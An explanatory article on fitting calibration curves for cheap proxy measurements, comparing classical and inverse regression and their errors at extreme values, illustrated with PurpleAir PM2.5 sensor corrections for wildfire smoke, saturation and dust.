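# Calibrating cheap measurements against trusted references, and checking them at extreme values

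## How a calibration curve is fitted and why it can fail at the extremes

Calibration means comparing a measuring instrument with a more trusted one and correcting its readings accordingly. It is needed because the best available measurement is often slow or expensive, and sometimes destroys the thing being measured. A laboratory analysis of water takes equipment and trained staff, while a field kit gives a number on the spot. If the kit's errors follow a pattern, an analyst can learn the pattern from samples tested both ways and correct later readings for it. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. Experts can judge whether a long answer is correct, but their time is scarce, so developers often use a program to grade answers.

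A proxy measurement is a cheap or fast substitute for a more trusted but costly one, called the reference measurement. Toutenburg and Shalabh (2001), in *Synthesizing the classical and inverse methods in linear calibration*, illustrate the relation with a bathroom scale. The maker loads the scale with known weights and marks the dial at each, and someone of unknown weight later reads the dial using those marks. The dial reading is the proxy and the known weight is the reference. An owner who distrusts the marks could repeat the exercise by asking forty visitors to stand on the scale and then on a clinic's balance. The visitors form a paired sample, meaning cases that both instruments have measured. The owner then uses the pairs to fit a calibration curve, which is a rule that turns a proxy reading into an estimate of the reference value. If the scale always reads 2 kg too high, the rule is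 to subtract 2 kg. The reference also has errors, since the balance may have drifted or a visitor may have taken off a coat between weighings.

In *Topics in Statistical Calibration*, Greenwell (2014) distinguishes two ways of collecting pairs. In controlled calibration, the experimenter chooses the reference values in advance, as the scale maker does with the weights. In natural calibration, the pairs are a random sample from a population, as they would be if the owner picked visitors by lot. The choice of correction depends a good deal on how the pairs were collected.

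### The shape of the curve

The simplest calibration curve is a straight line, estimate = a + b × reading. The usual fitting method, least squares, chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors over the paired sample. Both are easy to estimate from a few dozen pairs, and the line gives an estimate for any reading, even one far above those in the paired sample. Where the instrument's response bends, analysts add terms in the square or cube of the reading, which makes the curve a polynomial. The extra terms let the curve follow the bend, but they also make it less reliable at the ends, where there are few points to constrain it. Beyond the last point, the term with the highest power dominates, and a polynomial that fitted the sample well can rise sharply or reverse direction.

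Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data, without assuming a formula for it. The standard algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, sorts the pairs by proxy reading and goes through the reference values in that order. Wherever a reference value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until no decrease remains. For example, reference values of 10, 14, 12 and 20, in order of their proxy readings, become 10, 13, 13 and 20.

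The method suits an analyst who is willing to assume only that a higher reading means a higher true value. It is weakest at the ends. The top step is estimated from a few pairs, sometimes just one (the 20 in this example), and the data don't limit how steeply the curve could rise beyond it. A common choice is to hold the curve flat from there, so that every reading above the highest one in the paired sample gets the same estimate.

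### Two directions of fitting

Regressing one variable on another treats the two unequally, so there are two possible straight lines. *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (Rivers and Boone, 2014) describes the method in Eisenhart's *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods* (1939) as the first solution to the calibration problem. In this method, the analyst regresses the proxy reading on the reference value, which gives reading = a + b × reference, and then solves for the reference value as (reading − a) / b. This is the inverted proxy-on-reference fit. In 1967 the statistician R. G. Krutchkoff proposed regressing the reference value directly on the reading, which is the reference-on-proxy fit.

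Toutenburg and Shalabh object to both the inverted fit and the reference-on-proxy fit. The inverted fit relies on a regression that predicts readings, although the user wants to predict the true value. The reference-on-proxy fit treats the true value as if it responded to the reading, although the true value causes the reading, as when a person's weight moves the pointer on a scale.

"Inverse regression" can refer to opposite procedures in the literature, so a reader has to check which variable the analyst was predicting when fitting the line. The dissertation *A comparison of the classical and inverse methods of calibration in regression* (1969) uses "inverse regression" for the calibration problem as a whole and "Inverse" for the reference-on-proxy estimator. Rivers and Boone follow the same usage. *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, by Parker, Vining and colleagues,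 uses "inverse regression" for the inverted proxy-on-reference fit and "reverse regression" for the reference-on-proxy fit.

For a precise instrument the choice hardly matters. Greenwell works through a cheap test for arsenic in water, calibrated on 32 samples with preselected concentrations. When the cheap test reads 3.0 µg/ml, the inverted fit gives an estimate of 2.941 and the reference-on-proxy fit gives 2.945. An identity connects the two:

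reference-on-proxy estimate = (1 − R²) × mean + R² × inverted estimate

Here the mean is the average reference value in the paired sample, and R² is the share of the variance explained by the straight line. In the arsenic data R² is 0.9936, so the reference-on-proxy fit pulls each estimate less than one percent of the way toward the mean. With a noisy proxy, the pull is much larger.

### A worked example

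In this example, a population's true values are normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. The proxy adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 and has no other error. We assume for now that the reference is perfect and the paired sample is a large random draw from the population.

The noise is independent of the true values, so the two variances add and the readings have a variance of 100 + 100 = 200. For the same reason, the covariance between reading and true value equals the variance of the true values, which is 100. A regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Regressing the reference on the proxy therefore gives a slope of 100/200 = 0.5, and since the line passes through the two means, the rule is estimate = 15 + 0.5 × reading. Regressing the proxy on the reference gives a slope of 100/100 = 1. That line is reading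 = reference, so inverting it leaves every reading unchanged.

Among cases with a true value of 60, proxy readings scatter around 60. The reference-on-proxy fit gives these cases an average estimate of 45, which is 15 too low, while the inverted fit gives the correct average of 60. Among all cases with a proxy reading of 60, however, the true values average 45. For these cases, the reference-on-proxy fit is correct on average, and the inverted fit overestimates by 15.

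Counting cases shows why the two results are consistent. Out of 10,000 cases, about 170 read 60 or more, but only 13 or 14 have a true value that high. Most of the high readings come from more ordinary cases with a large positive error, because there are so many ordinary cases.

The table adds the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which counts both bias and scatter.

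| | Reference-on-proxy fit | Inverted proxy-on-reference fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 15 + 0.5 × reading | reading unchanged |
| Average error, true value 60 | −15 | 0 |
| Average error, reading 60 | 0 | +15 |
| Root mean square error, whole population | 7.1 | 10 |
| Root mean square error, true value 60 | 15.8 | 10 |
| Root mean square error, reading 60 | 7.1 | 16.6 |

The bias at high values therefore depends on whether it is calculated for a given true value or for a given reading, and neither fit serves both uses. A regulator who wants to know whether a pollution monitor will miss dangerous air needs the bias for a given true value. If a resident sees a high reading and is deciding whether to leave the house, the relevant bias is the one for that reading.

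The drop in slope from 1 to 0.5 is an example of regression dilution. Noise in the predictor spreads the points sideways and flattens the line, multiplying its slope by the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the readings. Noise in the predicted variable only scatters the points up and down, so the slope is still right on average. With repeated readings of the same cases, one can estimate the predictor's noise and divide the slope by that ratio. In the example, this restores the slope to 1 and turns the reference-on-proxy fit into the inverted one. But the flattened slope is the right one for predicting the true values of new cases from the same population, measured in the same way, and adjusting it makes those predictions worse.

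A calibration curve is suited only to cases measured in the same way as those used to fit it. If a user averages four readings per case, the noise falls to a standard deviation of 5 and the right slope rises to 100/125 = 0.8, so a curve fitted on single readings would shrink the estimates too much. Averaging also makes the choice of direction matter less. When both fits are redone on the averages, their root mean square errors fall to 4.5 and 5.

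Noise in the reference flattens the slope of proxy on reference. If the reference has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, that slope drops to 0.8. Inverting the fit gives a slope of 1.25, so a reading of 60 becomes an estimate of 67.5. The inverted fit then overstates cases with a true value of 60 by 7.5 on average, even though it was chosen to be accurate at a given true value. The reference-on-proxy slope stays at 0.5. Some methods allow for error in both measurements, but they require outside information on how noisy each one is.

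### The dispute over the two fits

Krutchkoff supported his 1967 proposal with simulations in which the reference-on-proxy fit had a smaller mean squared error than the inverted fit throughout. In the controversy that followed, which Greenwell recounts, E. J. Williams replied in 1969 that mean squared error was the wrong criterion. The inverted fit divides by an estimated slope that can in principle be arbitrarily close to zero, so the theoretical variance of the result is infinite. Parker and colleagues don't consider this a problem for real instruments. They point out that with a true slope of 1 and noise of 0.01, a slope of zero is a hundred standard deviations away.

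Joseph Berkson and Max Halperin showed that in large samples the reference-on-proxy fit has the smaller error only for true values in an interval around the mean, so it is the less accurate fit at extreme values. In the worked example, that interval runs from about 13 to 47. About 92 percent of the population lies inside it, so an average over the population favours the reference-on-proxy fit.

*On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970), a comment on Krutchkoff's paper, likewise found that his conclusion holds only for small samples and that taking more than one reading per case reduces the advantage. Krutchkoff had concluded by 1969 that the inverted fit is better for large samples when the user extrapolates beyond the data. He and Halperin then compared the fits by a different criterion, how often each one came closer to the true value, and got opposite answers. Greenwell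 attributes the contradiction to the different ranges of true values they considered.

In 1970, Bruce Hoadley gave a justification for Krutchkoff's estimator. Bayes' theorem leads to the reference-on-proxy estimate if, before taking the reading, one believes that the true value comes from a particular bell-shaped distribution centred on the mean of the paired sample. Someone without grounds for that belief lacks this reason to pull the estimate toward the mean. *Exact Mean Squared Error Comparisons of the Inverse and Classical Estimators* later proved that neither estimator dominates the other in a setting with several kinds of reading per true value.

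Greenwell finds that this literature does not settle which fit is better. For inference about an unknown value, he prefers the inverted fit after controlled calibration and the reference-on-proxy fit after natural calibration. The worked example supports this preference. If an experimenter had chosen true values spread evenly from 0 to 60 instead of sampling the population, their variance would be 300, the reference-on-proxy slope would be 300/400 = 0.75, and a reading of 60 would give an estimate of 52.5. In the actual population, cases with that reading still have an average true value of 45. The estimate is too high because the reference-on-proxy slope depends on which true values the experimenter chose, whereas the inverted fit is the same for either set.

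The same dependence limits calibration transfer, which means using a curve fitted on one population, period or AI system for another. In a second population with a mean of 50 and the same spread, cases measured at 60 have true values averaging 55, but the curve from the original population would give an estimate of 45.

Parker and colleagues derived approximate formulas for the bias of each fit at a given true value. Applied to the worked example, their formula for the reference-on-proxy fit gives a bias of −15 at a true value of 60, and adding more pairs of the same kind does not change it. The inverted fit has a small bias in the opposite direction, away from the mean. This bias is about +0.3 with 101 pairs and shrinks as more are added.

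The paper also reports simulations with small paired samples, including one with six known values between −1 and 1. With noise of 0.01, the 95 percent prediction intervals at the ends of the range were 0.061 wide for both fits. With noise of 0.5, they averaged about 6.5 wide for the inverted fit and 2.9 for the reference-on-proxy fit. At that noise level, estimates at the ends were biased outward by about 0.13 for the inverted fit and inward by about 0.18 for the reference-on-proxy fit. (The paper's tables print these biases with the opposite sign from its formulas.) With a very noisy instrument and very few pairs, the inverted fit is less biased at the ends but so imprecise that the lower bias may be of little use.

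### What goes wrong at the extremes

Shrinkage toward the mean, the −15 of the worked example, is only one way a corrected reading can be wrong at the top of the range. It comes from random noise in the proxy, so a better instrument or averaging several readings will reduce it, but a larger paired sample will not. It is a property of the fit, though it can look like a fault in the instrument. With low-cost air sensors, for instance, the same arithmetic underestimates the heaviest smoke.

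Saturation is a loss of response in the instrument itself. As the true value rises, the reading rises less and less, until quite different high values give nearly the same reading. Take a sensor without noise whose reading is 100 × true / (true + 50). A true value of 50 reads 50, a true value of 200 reads 80 and a true value of 400 reads 89. Inverting this formula to estimate the true value magnifies any error in the reading, especially at high values. An error of one unit in the reading corresponds to an error of about 2 units in the true value at 50, 12.5 at 200 and 40 at 400. A straight line fitted to the lower part of such a curve will understate everything above it. Greenwell notes that the reference-on-proxy fit is also less appropriate where the curve flattens out. If the response stops altogether, no correction can recover the true value, and the user can report only a lower bound.

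Extreme cases are rare by definition, and so a random paired sample contains few of them. In the worked example an analyst would need about 740 pairs to expect even one with a true value of 60 or more. Parker and colleagues give an approximate variance for a single prediction from the inverted fit:

(noise variance / slope²) × (1 + 1/n + (true value − mean)² / S)

Here n is the number of pairs and S is the sum of the squared distances of the reference values from their mean. With 20 pairs from the example's population, the standard deviation of a prediction is about 10.2 at the mean and 12.3 at a true value of 60. This increase is modest, but the formula is valid only if the line stays straight all the way up. Without pairs at the top, nobody can check that assumption, and the computed interval does not include the risk that it is false. The remedy is to collect extreme cases deliberately,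 as the scale maker does by loading heavy weights. An analyst who does this has moved from natural to controlled calibration and should reconsider the direction of the fit.

Extreme cases may also differ in kind from the rest. Suppose the cheap arsenic test also responds to a second metal, and the wells with the most arsenic happen to contain a lot of that metal. A curve fitted on ordinary wells would overstate the arsenic in these wells, no matter how many ordinary wells were used to fit it. Tap water spiked with a lot of arsenic wouldn't reveal the problem, because it lacks the second metal. The paired sample therefore needs to include extreme cases of the kind that occur in use.

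When someone picks cases because they read high, the readings tend to overstate the true values. Noise pushes readings of a true 60 up or down evenly, but the errors do not average out among the top-ranked cases, because upward errors help put cases there. This is why the inverted fit overstates the true value by 15 at a reading of 60. The reference-on-proxy fit allows for this effect as long as the cases come from the same population as the paired sample, but it fails when the cases are selected differently. For example, if someone takes 100 readings of a single case with a true value of 30 and keeps the highest, that reading will average about 55. The reference-on-proxy fit reduces it to about 42.5, which is still far too high. An AI system that searches for outputs with a high score creates a more severe form of the same problem.

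The choice of which cases to re-measure can also bias the fit. If a laboratory re-measures only cases with high proxy readings, the line that predicts the reference from the proxy remains valid in that range. The line that predicts the proxy from the reference is biased, because the sample is missing cases whose true value was high but whose proxy happened to read low. If the laboratory picks cases by their reference values, the line that predicts the reference from the proxy is biased instead.

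How large these errors look depends on whether they are expressed in absolute terms (in the units of the measurement) or relative terms (as a fraction of the true value). In the worked example, the reference-on-proxy fit gives 45 for a true 60, an absolute error of −15 and a relative error of −25 percent. For a true 10 it gives 20 on average, an absolute error of +10 and a relative error of +100 percent. The error is therefore larger at the top of the range in absolute terms but larger at the bottom in relative terms. The same choice affects how the line is fitted. Ordinary least squares gives an absolute error of a given size the same weight at every level, so a few cases with high values can dominate the line if the noise grows with the level. Fitting on logarithms instead gives equal weight to equal proportional errors.

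### Checking the extremes

A residual is the corrected reading minus the reference value for the same case, so a negative residual means the corrected reading is too low. The basic check is to group the cases by level and look at the number of cases and the average and spread of the residuals in each group. This check needs pairs of readings and reference values that were not used to fit the curve, because least squares with an intercept forces the residuals to average zero across the sample used for fitting, even if they do not in new cases.

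Like "at the top", "by level" is ambiguous because it can refer to the true value or the reading. In the worked example, the reference-on-proxy residuals fall by 0.5 per unit of true value but show no trend against the reading. The residuals of the inverted fit are flat against the true value but rise by 0.5 per unit of reading. An analyst who plots residuals against only one of the two can therefore present either fit as free of bias. Both plots use the same pairs, so making the second needs no extra measurements.

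The Bland–Altman plot is the standard way to show how well two measurements agree. For each case, the analyst plots the difference between the two measurements against their average. One horizontal line marks the mean difference, and two more mark the limits of agreement, which are 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below that mean. About 95 percent of differences fall between these limits if the differences are roughly normal and have the same spread at every level. In the worked example, the limits are about ±19.6 for the inverted fit and about ±13.9 for the reference-on-proxy fit. A funnel that widens to the right indicates that errors grow with the level, in which case it may be better to plot relative differences. Points that bend away from zero at the right-hand end may be a sign of saturation.

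A Bland–Altman plot has the average of the two measurements on its horizontal axis, as a compromise for situations in which both contain error. When one measurement is much noisier than the other, the differences can tilt with the average even without bias. In the worked example, the differences for the inverted fit rise by 0.4 per unit of the average, although that fit is unbiased at every true value. For the reference-on-proxy fit, they fall by 0.4. A tilt is therefore a reason to investigate further, but does not by itself show that the instrument misreads high values.

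A high correlation is weaker evidence than any of these plots. Correlation measures how closely the points follow some straight line, which need not be the line of equality. A proxy that always reads half the true value has a correlation of 1 with it. In the worked example, both corrections have a correlation of 0.71 with the truth, yet they differ by 15 at a reading of 60. Correlation also depends on the spread of the cases. If the true values had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, the same noisy proxy would have a correlation of 0.95 without being any more accurate.

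A small average error can hide large errors at the extremes, because ordinary cases make up nearly all of the average. Suppose a correction is exact for 990 cases out of 1,000 and 40 units too low for the ten highest. The average error is only −0.4. Someone who cares about those ten cases has to check their residuals separately, and ten cases provide only limited evidence about the error in the next extreme case.

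## Low-cost air sensors in wildfire smoke

PM2.5 is the mass of airborne particles with an aerodynamic diameter below 2.5 micrometres, usually given in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). Particles this small can pass through the lungs into the bloodstream, and studies link short and long exposure to higher mortality. At most US monitoring sites the concentration is below 10 µg/m³ on a typical day, but in wildfire smoke it can stay above 800 for hours. Regulatory monitors are too expensive to put everywhere, and the one nearest a fire may be 50 to 100 miles away. Households and public agencies have filled many of the gaps with sensors that cost a few hundred dollars.

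The reference measurement in the United States is the Federal Reference Method, in which a pump draws air through a filter for 24 hours and a laboratory weighs the particles caught on the filter. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also approves automatic monitors that give a value every hour. Some collect particles on a tape and measure how much beta radiation the deposit absorbs. Others weigh the particles on a vibrating element. Still others, like the Teledyne T640, measure the light scattered by the particles.

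The low-cost sensor is the PurpleAir, which costs $230 to $260 and contains two laser units made by Plantower. In each unit, a fan draws air past a laser, a detector picks up light that the particles scatter sideways, and software converts the signal into mass. The conversion relies on assumptions about the particles' size and composition, because both affect how much light a given mass scatters. *An evaluation of the U.S. EPA's correction equation for PurpleAir sensor data* (Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) cites laboratory tests in which the Plantower unit reported 2.5 times the true mass for wood smoke but only 0.23 times the true mass for oil mist, whose droplets were about seven times as wide as the smoke particles. Many particles also take up water from damp air and then scatter more light. Plantower set its conversion using outdoor air in several Chinese cities and has not published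 the exact algorithm.

Each sensor reports two versions of its PM2.5 measurement, in columns labeled cf_1 and cf_atm. They are identical up to about 25 µg/m³, but in dense smoke the cf_atm value is two thirds of the cf_1 value. A correction for one column is therefore wrong for the other at high concentrations. PurpleAir also had the two labels reversed until late 2019. Below, "reading" means the cf_1 value.

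### The US-wide correction

Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, sought a single equation to correct every PurpleAir sensor in the country. A single equation can work because sensors of this model agree closely with each other, even when they are all wrong. The researchers began with data from 53 sensors at 39 monitoring sites in 16 states, collected from September 2017 to January 2020. They accepted only sensors that air agencies ran beside their own monitors, because the owner of a public sensor may have moved it indoors or entered a false location.

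The researchers averaged all measurements over 24 hours and checked the two laser units in each sensor against each other. They discarded any day on which the units' averages differed by both more than 5 µg/m³ and more than 61 percent. They dropped three sensors entirely. The final analysis used almost 12,000 daily pairs.

Iowa at first supplied 55 percent of the pairs, so the researchers cut its share to match California's. They kept every Iowa day with a high sensor reading and drew a random sample of the others, which preserved the rare high values. Selecting days by their sensor readings may have biased the fit, but probably only slightly, since those readings follow the monitors closely.

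They used an inverted proxy-on-reference fit, with relative humidity as a second predictor of the sensor reading, and obtained:

PM2.5 = 0.524 × reading − 0.0862 × humidity + 5.75

Humidity is in percent and comes from the sensor's own hygrometer. According to the equation, each additional µg/m³ of particles raises the sensor's reading by about 1.9, and each additional percentage point of humidity raises it by about 0.16. At 50 percent humidity, the equation converts a reading of 100 to an estimate of 54 µg/m³.

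Before correction, the sensors' cf_atm values, which PurpleAir displays on its public map, overestimated PM2.5 by about 40 percent in most of the country. The correction reduced the root mean square error from 8 to 3 µg/m³, in a dataset with an average concentration of 9 µg/m³. Models that added temperature and dew point fitted slightly better, with an error of 2.42 instead of 2.52 µg/m³, but their coefficients changed a good deal when the researchers left out different states or months, so they kept the simpler equation.

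They also refitted the equation several times, each time leaving out one state's data and testing the result on that state. In these tests the sensors gave the right category of the Air Quality Index (AQI), the EPA's public health scale, on 91 percent of days, one category too low on 3 percent, and one too high on 6 percent. This is good evidence that the correction transfers between states under ordinary conditions.

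The reference measurements also had errors. Audits suggested that nearly all the agencies' filter measurements were 1 to 22 percent too low. Ten automatic monitors, all T640s or the related T640x, read more than 10 percent higher than filters beside them. Barkjohn and colleagues got a slope of 0.492 when they fitted the equation to filter data alone, and 0.537 when they used only data from automatic monitors. At a sensor reading of 300 µg/m³, the difference in slope changes the estimate by about 14 µg/m³.

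The paired sample contained little smoke. Only 3.8 percent of the pairs had a monitor value above 20 µg/m³, and the highest was 109 µg/m³. The researchers saw signs that some bias might remain above 60 µg/m³ and called for more data. They still expected the equation to work in smoke, because a separate correction for US fires had almost the same slope. At a sensor reading of 300 µg/m³, the smoke correction gives about 150 µg/m³ and the US-wide equation gives about 160 µg/m³.

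### Saturation in extreme smoke

At still higher concentrations, the sensor begins to saturate and the straight-line correction gives estimates that are too low. Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*, extended the correction to cover this range. They combined 116,376 hourly pairs from sites with ordinary air and 18,082 from sites that smoke had reached. Nearly 90 percent of the smoke-site hours came from August to October 2020, when large fires burned in the western states. For the smoke sites, they used public sensors within about 3 km of a monitor, a looser standard than in the 2021 study.

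The T640 measures scattered light, as the PurpleAir does, and its response is also nonlinear at high concentrations. The researchers therefore discarded its values above 35 µg/m³ and did not use any T640 as a reference during smoke events. Otherwise, its nonlinearity could have hidden part of the PurpleAir's saturation. Many of the portable monitors near the fires lack the EPA's formal approval, but earlier tests had found them accurate in smoke up to 1,500 µg/m³.

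The new correction keeps the 2021 line up to a reading of about 570. Above about 611 it uses a quadratic that leaves out humidity:

PM2.5 = 0.000421 × reading² + 0.392 × reading + 3.44

Between readings of 570 and 611, the estimate is a weighted average of the two formulas. The weight on the quadratic is 0.0244 × reading − 13.9, which rises from zero to one over that range.

Suppose a sensor reads 1,000 at 50 percent humidity. The line gives 524 − 4.3 + 5.75, or about 525 µg/m³. The quadratic gives 421 + 392 + 3.44, or about 816. If the quadratic is right, the line underestimates the smoke concentration by more than a third at this reading.

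The formulas imply that the sensor responds more weakly at high concentrations. On the straight part of the curve, each additional µg/m³ raises the reading by about 1.9, but at a reading of 1,000 the increase is only about 0.8. A one-unit error in the reading therefore changes the estimate by 1.2 µg/m³ at that level, compared with 0.5 on the straight part.

The choice of formula can affect workers' safety. California requires employers to make outdoor workers wear respirators once PM2.5 exceeds 500 µg/m³. At 50 percent humidity, the quadratic reaches 500 at a sensor reading of about 716, and the line reaches it at about 951. An employer who relied on the line would leave workers unprotected at readings between those two values.

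The blend also has a drawback, which is its steepness. As the reading rises from 570 to 611, the estimate climbs from about 300 to about 400 µg/m³, so an error of 10 units in the reading moves the estimate by 20 to 28 µg/m³, more than it does on either side of this range. A sensor with a steady error could show a sudden jump when the smoke is thickening gradually.

Other data support the finding that the line is too low in the heaviest smoke, but not the exact size of the shortfall. Jaffe and colleagues compared corrected sensors with regulatory monitors during 28 smoke events and found that the 2021 line was accurate on average but about 20 percent too low above 600 µg/m³. The 2022 quadratic implies an underestimate of 29 percent at 600 µg/m³, where the sensor would read about 813 and the line would correct that to 427.

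Evidence from Indonesia suggests a smaller correction factor at extreme readings. In *Catastrophic impact of extreme 2019 Indonesian peatland fires on urban air quality* (2024), Grosvenor, Ardiyani and colleagues calibrated PurpleAir sensors against filter samples in peat smoke and obtained a factor of 0.49, close to the US slope. The sensors have a nominal maximum of 1,000 µg/m³, and 2.7 percent of the readings exceeded it. For these, the researchers derived a separate formula from combustion-chamber tests, 0.67 × reading − 225. At a reading of 1,500 this gives 780, about half the 1,539 that the US quadratic gives and almost the same as the US line. The disagreement shows that the quadratic is uncertain at readings where the squared term makes up most of the estimate, but it can't show which formula is wrong, because peat smoke differs from forest-fire smoke and the two groups may have used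 different data columns.

*Correction*, a notice published in 2024, fixes an error in how the high-concentration line was calculated in one figure of the US extension. It also redraws a second figure and revises the discussion of a Canadian correction equation, whose developers had reported the wrong PurpleAir data column. With the right column, the Canadian equation matches the US one at low concentrations but gives much lower values in extreme smoke. According to the notice, the scientific conclusions are unaffected.

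Users who cite "the EPA correction" may also mean different formulas. Jaffe and colleagues describe the version on the EPA's Fire and Smoke Map as a five-part curve applied to the cf_atm column. *The Relationship between Indoor and Outdoor Fine Particulate Matter*, a study of a Chicago high-rise, applies the straight-line formula only to readings below 343. Anyone comparing corrected values from two sources needs to check which formula and column each used.

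### Whether the errors concentrate at the top

Barkjohn and colleagues (2022) report the extended correction's errors by concentration band. Most of the bands are centred on the boundaries between AQI categories, and some have gaps between them. The percentage errors are relative to the concentrations in each band.

| PM2.5 (µg/m³) | Paired hours | Average error | Root mean square error (µg/m³) | Root mean square error (relative) |
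|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 90,960 | −5% | 3 | 54% |
| 10–14 | 15,205 | −10% | 4 | 31% |
| 28–42 | 2,196 | +4% | 9 | 27% |
| 44–66 | 1,291 | +9% | 12 | 22% |
| 120–180 | 503 | +2% | 18 | 12% |
| 200–300 | 475 | −5% | 31 | 12% |
| 400–600 | 230 | 0% | 89 | 18% |
| above 600 | 189 | −7% | 216 | 25% |

Absolute errors are largest at the highest concentrations, with the root mean square error rising in every band, from 3 to 216 µg/m³. Hours above 600 µg/m³ make up less than 0.2 percent of the hours in the table but account for about 70 percent of the total squared error. The root mean square error across all bands is about 11 µg/m³, and without the hours above 400 µg/m³ it would be about 4. A single figure for the whole dataset therefore depends mainly on how much extreme smoke the dataset includes.

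Relative error is largest in clean air, at 54 percent, because an error of 3 µg/m³ is large compared with a concentration of 5 or 6. Such an error seldom changes the health advice. Relative error falls to 12 percent in the bands from 120 to 300 µg/m³, then rises to 25 percent above 600. It is therefore lowest in smoke that is heavy but still within the linear part of the sensor's response.

The average errors are small even at the highest concentrations, at 0 percent from 400 to 600 and −7 percent above 600. The extension removed most of the systematic underestimate in these data, and the remaining error is mainly scatter between individual hours. Some of this scatter may reflect real differences in the smoke, because a plume can be much thicker at a sensor than at a monitor 3 km away, or the reverse.

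The estimates for the top band rest on only 189 hours of data, less than eight days, and consecutive hours in the same plume are not independent tests. The next fire may also produce different smoke. Barkjohn and colleagues applied the EPA's performance targets for hourly averages to each site. Only 5 of the 15 smoke sites met them, compared with 12 of the 13 sensors in ordinary air.

### Missed peaks in Baltimore

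Corrected sensors can also miss peaks at concentrations far too low for saturation. Heffernan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *A dynamic spatial filtering approach to mitigate underestimation bias*, trace this to the common practice of regressing the monitor's value on the sensor reading, which is the reference-on-proxy fit. They prove three propositions about what happens as the paired sample grows:

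- If the true concentration really is a linear function of the reading and the weather, plus random error, the residuals of the reference-on-proxy fit are negatively correlated with the true concentration.
- The same is true if the reading is a linear function of the true concentration plus random error, which they consider the more realistic model of a sensor.
- Under that second model, the residuals of the inverted proxy-on-reference fit are uncorrelated with the true concentration, provided that the slope stays away from zero.

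The propositions give only the direction of the effect. Its size depends on R², because the residual falls by 1 − R² for each unit increase in true concentration. With an R² of 0.8, the estimate for a day that is 30 µg/m³ above average will be about 6 µg/m³ too low.

Heffernan and colleagues list the US-wide correction among the regressions with this flaw. But Barkjohn's group used the inverted fit, so the negative correlation in the first two propositions does not apply to their equation. It falls short in extreme smoke because the sensor loses response.

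The data come from a network of sensors at 36 locations in Baltimore. The city had one continuous regulatory monitor, with two of the network's sensors beside it. An earlier calibration had regressed the monitor's readings on those of the two sensors, adjusting for humidity, temperature, weekends and daylight. Between December 2019 and May 2020, the monitor recorded 428 hours of moderate or unhealthy air, which then meant more than 12 µg/m³. The calibrated sensor readings were in the good range for 23 percent of those hours.

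This figure is weaker evidence of systematic underestimation than it seems, because any noisy instrument will put some hours on the wrong side of a threshold. The sensors also reported 4 percent of the 3,672 good hours (about 150) as moderate or unhealthy and made the opposite error in about 100 hours, so they did not report too few hours above 12 µg/m³ overall. The readings for 23 December 2019 show underestimation more directly. The monitor recorded a daily average of about 35 µg/m³, while the calibrated sensor beside it gave about 20.

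The first step of the remedy is the inverted fit, which divides by the fitted slope. In this network the slope varies with the weather, so it may sometimes approach zero and make the estimate absurdly large. In simulations, the inverted fit alone was more accurate than the reference-on-proxy fit when air quality was moderate or unhealthy, but slightly less accurate overall.

Heffernan and colleagues stabilize the estimates by combining them with a statistical map of the city's pollution, which they update with the latest values from regulatory monitors. The map is a Gaussian process, a model in which nearby places tend to have similar concentrations. For a single sensor, the combination reduces to a weighted average:

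estimate = (1 − w) × map prediction + w × inverted estimate

w = slope² × map variance / (slope² × map variance + noise variance)

The map variance measures the uncertainty of the map's prediction at that location, and the noise variance describes the sensor's noise. When the slope is close to zero, w is too, so the unstable estimate gets little weight. This is still shrinkage, but it pulls the estimate toward what the monitors are recording at that time. On a day when the whole city is polluted, the map prediction is also high, so it does little to lower the peak.

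In simulations, this method had an overall root mean square error at least 20 percent lower than the reference-on-proxy fit when the spatial model was correct, and it also did better when the model was wrong. The test on real data used only five daily values, recorded in December 2019 by a second monitor outside the city that the researchers had not used for fitting. The new method came closer than the older one on all five days, and on 23 December its 95 percent interval included the true value, unlike the older method's.

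The conditions that day favoured the method because pollution was high at both monitors. A plume that reached one neighbourhood but no monitor would be harder to detect, because the map would lower a correct high estimate. Above 50 µg/m³, hourly estimates from sensors near the downtown monitor were also still somewhat lower than the monitor's readings.

### Dust, other fires and New York

A correction can also fail because the particles have changed, though the differences among wildfires are moderate. In *Wildfire Smoke Adjustment Factors for Low-Cost and Professional PM2.5 Monitors*, Delp and Singer (2020) derived an adjustment factor of 0.48 for PurpleAir sensors from the Camp Fire in Northern California. They found that the right factor varies between fires and within a single fire. Even so, applying one factor everywhere reduced the bias from roughly twofold to 20 to 30 percent or less.

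Dust causes much larger errors. Jaffe and colleagues examined 50 pollution events, of which 16 were winter pollution in cities, 28 were smoke and 6 were Saharan dust that reached the southern United States in June 2020. For each event, they regressed the regulatory values on the corrected sensor values, so a slope above 1 means the corrected sensor reads too low. With the 2021 equation, the average slope was 1.00 for urban pollution and 0.99 for smoke, but in dust the corrected sensors underestimated PM2.5 by a factor of 5 to 6.

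The sensor underestimates dust because dust particles are larger than smoke particles and scatter less light for the same mass, and because its weak fan fails to draw some of them in to the laser. A model of the Plantower unit, cited in the paper, predicted that it would underestimate dust by 70 to 90 percent. Peak hourly concentrations in the six dust events were 52 to 72 µg/m³, well within the range where the sensor responds linearly to smoke, so more paired readings from dense smoke would not correct the error.

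The error was hard to see in the readings. In one dust event, the sensor and monitor had a correlation of 0.82 but a slope of 6.76. The study selected events with good correlations, so its data cannot show how often the two instruments disagree in timing as well as level.

Keeler, a California town beside a dry lake bed, has both smoke and dust, and more than three years of data from there gave the same result. Jaffe and colleagues found that the sensor's ratio of small to large particle counts differed between dust and smoke. They used this ratio in a modified equation, which improved the estimates for some dust events but not reliably for all.

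They also tested the newer EPA formula and found slopes of 0.95 for urban pollution and 0.88 for smoke. The paper's abstract describes this as a slight underestimate, but in the paper's regression a slope below 1 means the corrected sensor reads too high. In the time series for a large smoke event in Washington State, the readings corrected with the new formula were also higher than the monitor's at the highest concentrations.

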